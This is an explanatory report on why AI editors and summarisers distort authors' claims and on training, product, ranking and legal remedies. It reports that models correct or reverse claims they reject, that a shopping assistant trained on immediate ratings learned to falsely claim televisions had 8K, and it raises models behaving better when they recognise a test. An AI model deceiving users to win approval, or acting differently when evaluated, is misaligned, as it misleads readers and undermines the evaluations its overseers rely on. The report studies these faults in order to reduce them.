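The clearest training result on faithful summarising concerns claims that a model would reject. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. All 22 model versions they tested summarised the acceptable version faithfully more often, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

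Preference training widened the gap. Zahraei and colleagues think this happened because the training data marked faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answer. When they rebuilt those pairs to mark the faithful summary as the better answer and repeated only that stage of training, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing safety-related data from training reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because improvements on safety topics came with losses elsewhere.

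Changing which answers count as better halved the fault, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a faithful editor. However, many of the failures were summaries that corrected or reversed a claim, which is not quite the same fault as losing hedges. The pressure to do this came partly from safety training, which involved no customer approval. Given real health misinformation posts, the models mostly softened the claims, so safety training can make summaries less certain while a preference for bold prose makes them more certain.

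Zahraei and colleagues also tested a public reward model. With short template answers of equal fluency, it scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics. With real summaries, it no longer tended to score the faithful one higher on safety topics. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the unfaithful summaries, which were fluent, well-organised corrections. This is the same trade-off as in the penalty calculation, where good prose can outweigh a change in meaning.

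#### Training editors

Two other projects trained editing systems with rewards that included a term for preserving meaning. Parkar and colleagues built a system that edits essays, mostly by learners of English, through small insertions, deletions and replacements. Its reward increased with readability, fluency and grammar, and decreased when the text drifted from the original. By the researchers' measure, the system kept 93% of the original content when trained with the drift penalty and 62% without it.

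Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Llama model to edit rude or unclear arguments to make them appropriate for a discussion. When they rewarded only appropriateness, 90% of the edited arguments passed an automatic test for it, but their similarity to the originals fell to 0.33, from 0.71 for the untrained model. When the reward also required each edit to be fluent, similar in meaning and typical of human editing, similarity stayed at 0.74, but only 42% of the arguments passed.

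The researchers then ran the trained editor on its own output until it had edited each argument 11 times. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the whole argument drifted, and its similarity to the original fell by 0.24. Human raters still ranked the eleventh version first for overall quality in 82% of comparisons. The raters hadn't written the arguments, and training on their votes would have taught a model to keep editing. Ziegenbein and colleagues designed the system to suggest edits that an author can accept or reject one by one, which gives the author a chance to stop the drift.

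Both editors were trained with general similarity scores, which barely change when a "may" is removed. The results show that a penalty can prevent large losses of meaning, but they don't show that it preserves hedges. *Sci2Pol* (2025) provides more direct evidence about scope. After training on example policy briefs, a model kept more closely to what each study covered and more consistently avoided causal claims the study didn't support.

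*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trains models to repair code by rewarding them for working programs and small edits. The size of the edit has ten times the weight of a working program, and any repair that fails gets a fixed negative score. Tests can show whether a program still works, and a smaller edit to code is usually safer, but neither is true of prose. Deleting "may" from a sentence is about the smallest edit possible, so a reward for small edits wouldn't prevent it.

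### Making guesses cost something

Other proposals reward a model for being honest about its own uncertainty. The best known is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026). Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI. They argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", just as it makes sense for a student to guess in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

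Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that has a probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) × L

points from answering. This is positive only when q is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

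Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that the model can adjust its caution to match. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions and a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered each question twice and said "I don't know" if its answers disagreed.

This precaution lowered every model's score on the usual measure, accuracy. GPT-5's, for instance, fell from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point, the precaution raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made its model more reliable. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. The precaution takes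 three model calls instead of one.

#### Whose uncertainty?

Kalai and colleagues' rule depends on how likely the model is to be right about the world, but an editor needs to know what the author said. Suppose a researcher writes that a drug "may" shorten hospital stays, and the assistant has read later trials and is 99% sure that it does. Under the rule, the assistant should say so plainly when asked about the drug. If it edits the researcher's sentence, it should keep "may", because the researcher's claim was tentative.

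The arithmetic can still help an assistant decide whether to change a sentence or leave it alone. Suppose an improvement earns 1 point and an edit that changes the meaning loses 9. The assistant should then edit only when it is more than 90% sure that its version makes the same claim. A lawyer could set a high penalty and someone writing a birthday message a low one. Nobody appears to have tested this use of the rule.

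### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can say how confident it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a reward of the form

1 − (c − a)²

where c is the stated confidence and a records whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). This is based on the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, and it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, it can expect a reward of 0.79. If it claims to be certain, it can expect only 0.70.

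A second reward encourages the model to state a confidence for each sentence that is close to a reference value. But with standard reinforcement learning, the model often produced gibberish, even after an extensive search for better settings.

Accurate confidence is also not enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

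These papers use "faithful" differently from an editor. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards claims that are faithful to the model's reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to add hedges that match their own uncertainty, using a procedure designed to leave the rest of the answer unchanged. That makes sense when a model is answering a question, but a model that edited an author's draft this way would replace the author's uncertainty with its own.

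A developer could adapt the Brier reward to editing by comparing the rewrite with the source instead of with the truth. In the notation used for certainty distortion, the reward becomes

1 − (c(rewrite) − c(source))² = 1 − δ²

which is highest when the rewrite sounds exactly as sure as the source. It would need a reliable measure of c. The people who compared sentence pairs for Belem and colleagues agreed only weakly about which sounded surer, so the reward for any one sentence would be noisy. It would also miss changes in scope or cause that leave the tone alone, so it could supplement a meaning check but not replace one.

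### Ratings after the consequences

A person who rates an answer right after reading it has to guess how it will turn out, and the answer can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after showing the rater what happened. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate the consequences.

The main test used a shopping assistant. A customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see each product's features. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't, because hopeful customers gave it good ratings. In the alternative method, a second model simulated the purchase and its outcome before the rating. The false claim then earned no reward, because the simulated television arrived without 8K. Even if the simulation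 contains mistakes, the assistant's answer can't influence them, so the assistant gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes.

In training, a larger Llama model played both the customer and the simulator, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, then rated the assistant again.

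| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally. A company that looked only at those ratings would see no reason to choose the honest assistant, even though it left customers far better off. In a separate test, the rate of sycophancy was slightly lower after training on outcomes (66.7%) than after training on immediate ratings (70.0%) or with no further training (68.5%). The main result concerns false claims that please a customer, so it is more relevant to sycophancy than to lost hedges.

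The main difficulty is simulating the outcome. A developer can use a shop's product table to check which televisions have 8K, but no such table exists for how a manuscript will fare. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages. To evaluate praise, a developer might use real outcomes instead, for example by asking writers to rate an assistant's verdict again after an editor accepts or rejects the piece. That could take months, and a rejection may have little to do with the quality of the writing.

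When an assistant edits a researcher's paper, a simulated reader could ask what a sceptical reviewer would, such as "You say the drug gets older patients home sooner. Which of your results shows that?" The researcher would then rate the edit knowing what problems the missing hedges could cause. A marked-up comparison of the original and the edit would be easier to produce and would show the same omissions, but not why they matter. Neither method would help when the author likes the bolder claim and only the readers are harmed by it. For that case, the developer would have to collect ratings from readers who had acted on the text and then learned what the source said.

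## What would make faithfulness pay for developers?

A developer that knows how to train a faithful editor still needs a reason to pay for it. Customers may not notice distortion or know which assistant is faithful, and the readers misled by distortion are often not customers. Product design, contracts, public rankings and law each address a different part of this problem, but there is little evidence for most of them.

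### Showing authors what changed

An assistant could mark every change it makes and separately flag any change in certainty or scope. If it gave the researcher reply B for the sentence about hospital stays, it might add a margin note: "Your draft used 'may'. This version states the finding as fact." The flag matters more than the marks because a rewrite can make dozens of changes, and the researcher could easily overlook a deleted "may" among them.

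Flags would help authors notice distortion, which becomes costly to the developer when they do. They would not help readers when an author sees one and keeps the bolder claim anyway.

The evidence that flags would work is indirect. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues left the AI's paragraph unchanged, so the opportunity to check may not be enough. No published experiment appears to have tested whether flags lead writers to restore their hedges or make customers more likely to renew.

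False alarms could ruin a feature that flags changes in meaning. Suppose an assistant edits 100 sentences and changes the meaning of 10. A check that catches 80% of those changes and wrongly flags 20% of the other sentences would produce 8 useful flags and 18 useless ones. Most writers would soon ignore them all. If the check wrongly flagged only 2% of the other sentences, about four in five flags would be useful.

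An assistant that points out its own distortions can also look worse to customers than a rival that makes the same ones without saying so. A developer could reduce this risk by returning the faithful version first and offering the bolder one as an option.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple has tried a much vaguer warning. In October 2024 it introduced AI summaries of iPhone notifications, including news alerts. One summary suggested that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. Another falsely reported that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. The BBC complained in December that the feature was damaging trust in its journalism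 and in news generally. Apple first promised to make it clearer when a text was a summary, then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

These were failures of faithfulness, not flattery, and much cruder than dropping a hedge. Anyone could open the article and see that the summary was false. The BBC was also an unusually powerful author, with a reputation to protect and a large audience to tell. When an assistant overstates a researcher's abstract, the researcher will probably never see the summary. Apple presumably had little to lose, since few people buy an iPhone for its news summaries.

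Apple has since brought news summaries back, first in a test version of iOS 26 and then in the public release. People who turn them on see a warning in red, quoted by 9to5Mac: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." They can also report concerns to Apple. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* questioned whether the new summaries were any better and showed another odd example. The complaint led Apple to suspend the feature and add a warning. It is unclear whether the summaries also became more faithful, because nobody appears to have published error rates for the old and new versions.

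The warning doesn't identify which summary is wrong, so readers have to check for themselves. If they have to open every article to do that, they gain little from the summaries.

### Buyers who can demand it in writing

A law firm, hospital or publisher can make faithfulness a condition of payment. The contract might define which changes count as unfaithful, limit how often they can occur, and entitle the buyer to a refund if the assistant exceeds that limit. The buyer would then know what it is getting before it commits, and the developer would have a direct financial reason to make the assistant faithful. The contract would also protect some readers, because these buyers often have to answer for what they publish.

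Testing such a promise takes less work than one might expect. Suppose a firm wants to be confident that the assistant distorts fewer than 1% of sentences. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no distortions in a random sample of 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A clean sample of 300 sentences is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Checking them at two minutes each takes ten hours, which a large firm can easily spare but most freelancers can't. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take a clean sample of about 3,000.

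Some professions could write the definition more easily than others. Radiologists have conventional phrases for degrees of doubt, so a hospital could list the ones an assistant must keep. In a contract, "may" and "shall" create different rights, and lawyers already argue over such words. A publisher could require the author to approve every flagged change, though it would have to settle disputes about style.

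The best evidence for this approach is a laboratory market run by Dulleck and colleagues, in which making sellers liable improved outcomes. But that market did not involve software, and no study appears to have measured the effects of faithfulness clauses.

Buyers may not need to do all the testing themselves. In September 2025, LMArena (2025), the company behind the Chatbot Arena ranking, began selling businesses and AI developers evaluations based on human feedback. A buyer would have to make sure the people giving feedback compared each edit with its source.

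Contracts could fail in several ways. Small buyers can't negotiate, and a developer could sell a faithful edition to professionals while leaving everyone else's unchanged. Some professional buyers also want exaggeration. A university's press office, for example, might welcome an assistant that changed "may shorten" to "shortens".

### What public rankings reward

Public rankings could help buyers who can't run their own tests. Developers respond strongly to the best-known one, even though it measures the wrong thing.

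Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's ranking, where it reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users found that the version released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked one, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. A comment on thezvi, an AI newsletter, complained that nearly all the winning answers opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear it was "a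 customized model to optimize for human preference".

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version, which ranked around 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The episode concerns flattery and style, and nobody has shown whether the customised model was better or worse at preserving an author's meaning.

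#### Trying many versions

Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. If a developer can choose to publish only its best result, luck alone improves its position. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top score will then be about 20 points too high on average.

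Developers can also learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The policy LMArena (2025) published that May allows only publicly available models in the public ranking. Developers can still test private versions, but if they test more than ten side by side, the score stays provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

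#### Correcting for style

Arena also tries to separate style from substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the correction works. They add features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × z))

where s is a model's score, g is the effect of length that best fits the votes, and z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes 500 words and the other 300. Then z is 200/800, or 0.25. If g is 1, the wordier model wins 56% of the time. Without the correction, the ranking would treat that advantage as quality. With it, the two models get the same score.

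Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The customised Maverick fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder, still far above the public version, which ranked 32nd. The first correction therefore accounted for only part of whatever Meta had changed.

Arena later corrected for emojis and emotional tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. With this correction added, the customised Maverick and Grok-3 fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

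The corrections rely on existing votes, not on an experiment that varied only style. Longer answers may also be better, so correcting for length could remove some real quality.

The corrections have a more basic limitation for faithfulness, because two rewrites that differ only in one "may" have almost the same length, formatting and tone. If voters slightly prefer the version without it, the corrected ranking counts that preference as substance. It does the same when voters prefer an answer that takes the user's side in a calm, neutral voice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That probably goes too far, since voters also favour correct answers, but it describes well how they would judge a lost hedge.

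### A ranking for faithful editing

Newer rankings measure more than preference. In July 2026, Arena (2026) launched a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy. Its Alignment Index, launched in October, compares 27 models in 90,000 sessions of real work and tracks failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims to have finished work that the model hadn't done. A public leaderboard from Prolific covers 37 behaviours, including admitting uncertainty and avoiding sycophancy.

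None of these rankings, as described, compares an edit with its source. A score for factual accuracy can reward unfaithfulness, because an assistant that silently corrects an author's mistaken claim makes the text more accurate. A separate ranking for faithfulness might add little, though. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in difficult scenarios and found that those scoring well in one category of behaviour tended to score well in the others. It is unknown whether this pattern extends to editing.

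A useful ranking of faithful editing would need:

- drafts from real authors who have listed what they mean to claim, with new drafts added regularly so that developers can't train on them;
- separate scores for claims made stronger, weaker or broader, and for how well the edit reads, since an assistant could otherwise win by returning every draft unchanged;
- judges with no stake in the result, because Arena found that models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do;
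- tests of the version that customers actually get, with every result published, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Arena.

It would also need a lot of edits. If one model distorts 10% of sentences and another distorts 12%, each would have to edit roughly 1,900 sentences for just a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Arena also sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't show that its rankings are biased, but a faithfulness ranking would be easier to trust if the buyers of assistants paid for it.

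A published ranking would let buyers compare assistants. The Maverick episode is good evidence that developers will work to move up a ranking, so a well-designed one could direct some of that effort towards preserving meaning. The ranking could fail if models learned to recognise the test and edited more carefully during it than in ordinary use. An independent auditor could reduce that risk by sampling edits from ordinary use. But to read private drafts, the auditor would need customers' consent and the developer's cooperation, and an auditor paid by the developer would have a reason to be lenient.

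Rankings and audits also encourage faithfulness only if buyers care about it. Someone who wants a bolder press release could use a faithfulness ranking to choose the least faithful assistant.

### What the law asks for

Law could protect readers even when customers don't want faithfulness, but most legal pressure so far concerns the harm that flattering chatbots do to vulnerable people. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposes 17 measures, including product recalls, independent audits and executive pay that doesn't reward sycophantic design. It says companies are unlikely to adopt these unprompted because they may conflict with how the companies make money. It doesn't test whether any of the measures work.

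A month later, 42 Attorneys General (2025), the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple. They blamed sycophancy partly on training that gives too much weight to users' approval. They made 16 demands, several nearly identical to Georgetown's, and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The letter isn't binding, but it warns that failing to add safeguards may break existing state laws on defective products and deceptive practices.

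Several of the measures could reduce flattery and leave lost hedges untouched.

| Measure | Flattery | Lost hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests before release | Buyers could compare models | No effect unless the tests include edits |
| Recall a product | OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update shows this is practical | Someone has to notice the fault first |
| Show a permanent warning | May lead users to discount praise | Doesn't show which hedge is missing |
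| Publish complaint figures | Users do complain about flattery | Low figures may only mean that few people noticed |
| Train raters to recognise sycophancy | May reduce rewards for undeserved praise | Helps only if raters also compare edits with sources |

Rules against sycophancy could make editing worse. Isley and colleagues found that some tests count considerate wording as sycophancy. A manager whose bonus depended on such a test could improve the score by making the assistant blunter and less likely to hedge.

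#### Harm to users and accuracy for authors

The incidents in the letter include suicides, psychosis and the sexual exploitation of children. A company could meet a duty to prevent such harm and still break a duty to edit accurately, or the reverse. The first duty depends on whether a conversation endangered someone, and the second would depend on whether a text still makes its author's claims, even if nobody was harmed.

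The letter's wording covers a little more than its examples. The Attorneys General use "delusional output" for anything false or likely to mislead the user. A summary that presents a possible diagnosis as definite would fit that definition. An edit of the user's own draft fits less well because it would mainly mislead the draft's readers. The Attorneys General don't mention summaries or rewrites in their demands, and reading the letter as a standard for editing would be a stretch.

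European law has a similar gap, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, which accompanied the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues on edits that shift opinions. The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act target harmful content, dangers to democracy and other large-scale risks, but neither deals directly with tools that gradually change what posts say. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, called this a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with".

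That claim is about laws written specifically for AI and online platforms, but general consumer law may already cover part of the problem. If a developer advertises an editor that "preserves your meaning" and knows that it often doesn't, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive without any new rule. Developers could avoid this by no longer making the promise. No statute or court ruling from 2026 appears to set a standard for how accurately an assistant must edit.

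### Objections

Checking edits for faithfulness costs money. In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT close to three billion messages a week asking it to modify text they had supplied. If checking each result cost a tenth of a cent, the bill would be about $150 million a year. That is around 15 cents for each of a billion users, which is affordable but hard to justify to a company whose customers haven't asked for the checks. Long documents would cost more. A developer could limit the expense by checking only professional accounts or only texts that contain hedges, though checking only hedged texts would miss cases where the assistant weakens a confident claim.

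Faithfulness rules might also make assistants too cautious. A developer that could lose a lawsuit over an overstated claim, but never over an understated one, would have its assistant add "may" to claims that don't need it. If "the scan shows a fracture" became "the scan may show a fracture", a doctor might delay treatment. Contracts, rankings and laws therefore need to penalise weakened claims as well as strengthened ones.

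Some people want flattery, and it's hard to see why a regulator should stop an adult from asking an assistant to be encouraging about their poems. A developer can offer a warm tone without changing the assistant's verdict, and lavish praise to someone who has knowingly asked for it. An assistant that makes a claim bolder at the author's request is also doing its job. The case for limiting such requests rests on harm to readers, but rules on advertising and professional conduct already make many authors responsible for what they publish. It may be enough to require the assistant to tell the author what it has changed, so that the author can't plausibly blame the software.

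The hardest objection to answer is that regulators can't define meaning precisely enough to enforce faithfulness to it. Belem and colleagues found that readers often disagree about which of two versions sounds more certain, so a developer could contest almost any individual case. Rather than judge individual cases, a regulator would do better to require developers to test their editors on a common set of drafts, publish the results and tell users when a rewrite changes a claim. The regulator could start with radiology. Someone other than the developers would have to choose the drafts, because developers could pick easy ones.
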